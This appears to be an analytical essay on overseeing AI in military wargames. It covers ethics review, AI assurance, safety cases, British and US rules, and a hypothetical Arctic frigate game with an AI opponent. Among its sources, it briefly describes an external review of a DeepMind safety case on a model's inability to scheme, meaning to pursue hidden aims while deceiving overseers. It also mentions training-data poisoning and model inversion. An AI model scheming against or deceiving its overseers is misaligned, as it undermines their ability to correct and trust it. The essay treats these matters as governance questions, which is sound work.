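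Much of the direct evidence also comes from models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the three models that Payne tested in early 2026. Newer models may well hold better discussions, as Lamparth and colleagues expected, and the old percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's systems. Problems that came from the games themselves will persist with newer models, because a scoring rule that rewards escalation, or an objective slipped into a briefing, would affect any player that tries to win.

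The first real decisions that such games influence may be about AI itself. NATO's centre held its trial to guide how it brings AI into training and planning, and the CIA and In-Q-Tel ran theirs to learn how intelligence officers could work with AI. If these organisations expand their use of AI because of these trials, they will do so without having measured whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

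## Responses, and other proposals for governing AI in wargames

Barzashka's two articles seem to have drawn little direct response. The clearest example is *Enhancing Wargaming with Artificial Intelligence*, in which Prymirenko, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who work for Ukrainian, American and Swiss defence organisations, quote her on bias and "lack of explainability", two weaknesses that wargames and AI models share. The second means that people struggle to understand how either of them produces knowledge. They also repeat her concern that "black-box" results might guide real policy without anyone being properly accountable. Their reference list gives the title of the Bulletin article but names the RUSI Journal as the publication, so it is unclear which article they used.

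Prymirenko and colleagues agree that AI should only support human players, and worry that people who rely on it will "unlearn" how to decide. But they are mainly interested in wargames as a safe place to test AI advisers and build trust in them. They suggest that an AI could eventually recommend courses of action and receive the authority to carry out the chosen one. They point out that people already trust AI to plan their driving routes, and ask why wargaming should be different. One answer is that a driver soon notices a wrong turn, while a ministry that adopts a bad war plan may not discover the mistake for years, if at all.

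Wargamers have been paying attention to AI. In October 2026 the newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026) published *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, the sixteenth part of a series. Its leading stories were a battlefield test for new American generals, a tournament between service members and AI, and a conference on AI in wargaming at the US Naval War College. Most proposals for governing wargames that use AI come from people who worked on the problem independently of Barzashka.

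### Which jobs to give the AI

One proposal came before Barzashka's articles, in a June 2023 report by Knack and Powell on the uses of AI in wargaming. They wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, with funding from the defence ministry's research laboratory. Barzashka cites it in the RUSI article. The last of its four main recommendations was for research into how wargames produce knowledge and how players decide, so that designers could build AI tools that "augment rather than add uncertainty to the validity of wargaming outputs". Such research is needed because nobody can tell whether an AI tool has improved a game's findings without knowing what made them sound.

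Ellison and Shepherd (2025), two researchers at a British university, took up that recommendation in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, which treats a wargame as an immersive thought experiment. They wrote the paper for a September 2023 conference panel that included Knack, and it does not cite Barzashka. In their view, a player's decision is valid evidence if it faithfully reflects how the player understood the situation, whether or not it succeeded. For example, two commanders might both withdraw a brigade, one because he fears encirclement and the other because he is setting a trap, and an analyst should learn something different from each.

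AI can therefore play only a supporting role in games meant to study or improve human decisions. Ellison and Shepherd would use it to produce realistic documents and video, test the rules before play, and record and analyse what the players do. They also insist that players know the rules before they make decisions, because otherwise the results depend on the umpire's whim. Many human umpires would fail to meet this requirement, as would a language model that makes up its rulings during play.

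Some evidence supports giving AI these jobs. Meerveld and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming*, asked wargaming experts to compare texts written by people and by a language model for various stages of a game. The model matched or beat the human writers in every task where a comparison was possible. This could help organisations short of skilled designers, although experts can rate a scenario highly because they share its assumptions.

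AI in a supporting role can also be harmful. Ellison and Shepherd look forward to sensors that capture "psycho-biological and behavioural information" about players. An AI that measures an officer's stress while he considers a nuclear strike makes no decisions in the game, but he might object to it more than to an AI opponent.

In their CSIS essay on democratising wargames, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross raise a different set of problems, starting with money. Typical American government games cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, nobody publishes clear accounts, and it is often uncertain who paid. Good players are also hard to book, especially Chinese or Russian citizens with links to their governments. They therefore propose that AI play some of the roles that Ellison and Shepherd reserve for people. This would make games shorter and cheaper, so designers could run several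 instead of one that is "often too big to fail", and academics and ordinary citizens could run their own.

The essay does not mention Barzashka, but like her it calls for better methods in wargames. It recommends that designers follow replication standards, including an inventory of the instructions they gave the AI and consistent labels for the data, which would help outsiders check a game. But the essay leaves the checking to the designers and their readers, and describes human imagination and a reluctant defence bureaucracy as "the only barriers to entry". Tadross worked for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US government, so at least one of the three had a commercial interest in lowering those barriers. Wider access would let more people challenge official games whose results are public. It would not make secret games easier to challenge, and it would also let anyone with an AI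 subscription produce a bad game that looks impressive.

At the other extreme, *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) proposed that conferences and journals refuse work whose stated aims are military, including AI for "strategic planning or command". The paper predates Barzashka's articles and addresses researchers who build AI for games of all kinds. Refusing such work would spare researchers from lending respectability to projects they think are wrong. But it would probably not stop ministries from using AI in wargames, and it would have kept the experiments that exposed the models' flaws out of the journals. Barzashka, by contrast, called in 2021 for more opportunities to publish.

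More recent European work is closer to her position. The introduction to *Research Papers on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Operational Environment and Wargaming* (Keturakis, Mutanen and colleagues, 2026), a Finnish National Defence University volume, calls for AI in wargaming to be "studied and governed from ethical perspectives", but none of the eight chapter titles mentions wargames. Kühne and Schreiber, in Hamburg, ask in *Wargaming in the age of AI* (2026) how automation affects games as a way of teaching officers to make ethically informed decisions. These writers support the general idea of oversight but don't say who would carry it out or what they would examine.

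### Safety cases

Matlin and Riedl, who come from AI research, are more specific. In their 2026 position paper, they demand an auditable safety case. Both had previously worked on *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), about language models in open-ended wargames, where players aren't limited to a fixed list of moves.

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and breaks it into smaller claims that can be supported with evidence. For a naval game, the main claim might be that the AI umpire is good enough to compare two patrol routes. The smaller claims might be that it follows the rulebook, that its rulings on test battles agree with those of experienced officers, and that replacing it with a different model does not change which route performs better. "Auditable" means that someone else can trace each claim to its evidence and reject the whole argument if the evidence is weak.

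Unlike an ethics review, a safety case can't be completed before the game begins, because some of its evidence comes from the game itself. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the finding. If they can't show that the umpire is good enough, the ministry should not rely on the finding, even if nobody has identified a specific error.

The Ministry of Defence already uses safety cases for aircraft, and at least one was a notorious failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, in which 14 people died. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A sponsor who already believes a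 wargame's result could easily treat a safety case for the game the same way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a safety case, or structured argument, in which Google DeepMind claimed that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. The main claim was also very broad, while the argument apparently covered only severe harm from misalignment. DeepMind's safety framework has two other risk categories, misuse and AI's contribution to machine-learning research. A wargame's sponsor could make the same mistake by claiming that a game is "fit to inform policy" when the evidence shows only that the AI obeyed the rules.

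The hardest question is how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism", replacing traditional safety methods with vague alternatives that make it easier to sell AI to the military. It argues that AI in defence must meet the same established risk thresholds as any other safety-critical system. Engineers can work with an acceptable rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour for aircraft, but nobody has an equivalent figure for misleading wargames because ministries seldom learn which games misled them. Until they do, reviewers will have to rely more on judgement when assessing a safety case for a wargame than for an aircraft.

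### The rules that already apply

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's research ethics committee reviews research with human participants that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. A game to study how officers make decisions with an AI would seem to qualify. A planning session with the same officers and the same AI probably would not, because the ministry would regard it as staff work. There is a similar gap in oversight of training, although Banks's 2021 warning about students in compulsory games applies to it directly.

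The ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI tells defence teams how to apply the ministry's 2022 AI principles throughout a system's life. It is not limited to weapons, so it should cover a language model that umpires a ministry wargame. But a game can reach a false conclusion even if its model is dependable, so the directive does not replace examining the conclusion.

The minutes of the MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) partly show how the ministry applied the 2022 principles in practice. Officials had held workshops with three project teams, working on intelligence and surveillance, command and control, and a way to predict the redeployment of personnel. None of the projects was a wargame. The teams found the workshops useful, and panel members thought the workshops helped guard against "ethics washing" in a way that checklists alone might not. The government's data ethics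 centre recommended an assurance framework, standard descriptions of models and datasets, and ethical requirements for suppliers.

They also noted that teams would have to balance the principles against military necessity. The panel's chair was one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants and also chaired the group responsible for advancing the AI strategy. That gave the panel influence, but it made the same person responsible for both speed and restraint. The kind of outside overseer Barzashka's argument may require would not have that conflict.

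Whether American rules cover a wargame depends heavily on what counts as research. The Common Rule, which the Pentagon and many other federal agencies have adopted, covers systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" that gather information about living people. A university experiment on how officers respond to AI advice easily qualifies, but a game about whether a fleet can supply an island may not, since its result applies to a single plan and the analysts may record nothing about the players.

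The rule also excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of defence and other national security missions, and lets each agency determine what those are. So the Pentagon can commission a wargame, use the result and decide that the human-subjects rule does not apply. Players in the games closest to real operations can therefore have the least protection, though there may be good reasons for the exclusion, because commanders can't ask a review board before every planning meeting. In both countries, the rules on human participants don't cover games played entirely by machines.

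### Six officers and an AI opponent

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether stationing two frigates near an Arctic island would deter Russia from seizing it. Six serving officers play the NATO side for two days. AI agents play the Russian president, defence minister and fleet commander, and another copy of the same language model adjudicates. Russia backs down in the game, and the ministry prepares to add the frigates to its plans.

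The example is plausible. NSI ran its Arctic game with an AI adversary to test whether one could be useful for crisis planning, partly because human experts who play adversaries are expensive and hard to supply in large numbers. Three kinds of review would cover different parts of the ministry's game.

| Review | Questions it covers | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Can an officer refuse or leave without damage to his career? Do the players know which voices are machines? Who keeps the transcripts? | Whether the AI's Russia is believable, and what the ministry does with the result |
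| AI assurance | Which version of the model is running? Does it follow the rules? Can an outsider tamper with it or extract secrets? | Whether the officers took part freely, and whether a reliable model is answering the right question |
| Safety case | Which decision will the result inform? What shows that the frigates caused Russia to back down? When should the ministry discard the result? | Harm to players, if the main claim is only about the finding, and any weakness its authors would prefer not to find |

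Now suppose the analysts replay the AI's side against the officers' recorded orders, ten times with the frigates and ten times without them. Russia backs down nine times with the frigates and eight times without, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the model usually backs down with or without the frigates, the original result was not evidence that they deter Russia.

The ethics committee would have had no reason to order the replay. The engineers were testing for reliability, so they might even have counted the model's steady behaviour in its favour. Only the safety case requires someone to show that the frigates made the difference, but a contractor might still leave out the comparison unless an independent reviewer insists on it.

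The contractor could have a motive to make the AI opponent easier to beat. In his chapter of the Finnish volume, Keturakis describes how designers of computer games deliberately hold back the machine opponent, since people lose interest if they cannot win. A firm that wants six satisfied officers and another contract may do the same, perhaps just by choosing the version of the AI that test players enjoyed most. The ministry would then learn how to deter an opponent designed to be beatable.

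The umpire needs separate attention because it shares the Russian players' assumptions. Wargamers and AI researchers can learn from each other about umpiring. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional umpiring practice to the AI systems that now grade other AI systems. It cites a paper that found language models to be unfair evaluators, and a proposal to replace a single AI judge with a panel of diverse models. The ministry could try such a panel if it can find models that differ enough.

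The reviews can also conflict over the transcripts, because an auditor would want to read them and an ethics committee would want to protect them. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues withheld only the information that would violate the human players' privacy. In the frigate case, the ministry could let a cleared auditor read the full transcripts on its premises and keep the officers' names out of the report.

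### Secrecy, delay and cost

A ministry can appoint reviewers who hold a clearance and do not report to the game's sponsor, since it cannot send a classified war plan to a university committee. The reviewers could examine the scenario in private, and the ministry could publish their questions and whether they approved the game's use, but not the plan. This is weaker than public scrutiny because outsiders would have to trust the reviewers, but it is better than leaving the sponsor to judge its own game.

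AI also gives secretive organisations a self-interested reason to accept review. Prymirenko and colleagues describe model inversion, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to reconstruct parts of a model's private training data. They also warn that attackers can corrupt the training data so that the model behaves in ways its users do not expect. A ministry that trains a model on past classified games and skips review in order to keep them secret may expose them.

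Delay is a more serious objection in a crisis, when a minister may want a game tomorrow and a full safety case could take months. Reviewers could do much of the work in advance by approving a particular model, rulebook and set of uses, and then examine only what has changed. But crises tend to be new, and a model that did well in games about Arctic shipping should not be trusted as much in a game about a coup in a nuclear-armed state. When a crisis is unlike those the model was tested on, reviewers could let staff use the game to look for possibilities they had overlooked, but not to rank the options for the minister.

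A review would add modestly to the cost of a government game that already costs a million dollars. For a student running a cheap AI game, it could cost far more than the game itself, which would defeat the CSIS essay's aim of letting more people take part. The review should therefore match the game's use. A classroom exercise needs attention to the students' welfare but no safety case for its result, while a game that may change where a navy sends its ships needs both.

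The problem with that answer is that a game's results may later be used for another purpose. A think tank might run a game as a demonstration, and a year later an official might cite it in support of a new weapon. The designers could not have known this would happen, and it would be unfair to make them pay for a review in advance. The official who wants to rely on the result should have to commission the safety case then, and the designers' duty would be to keep the records needed for it.
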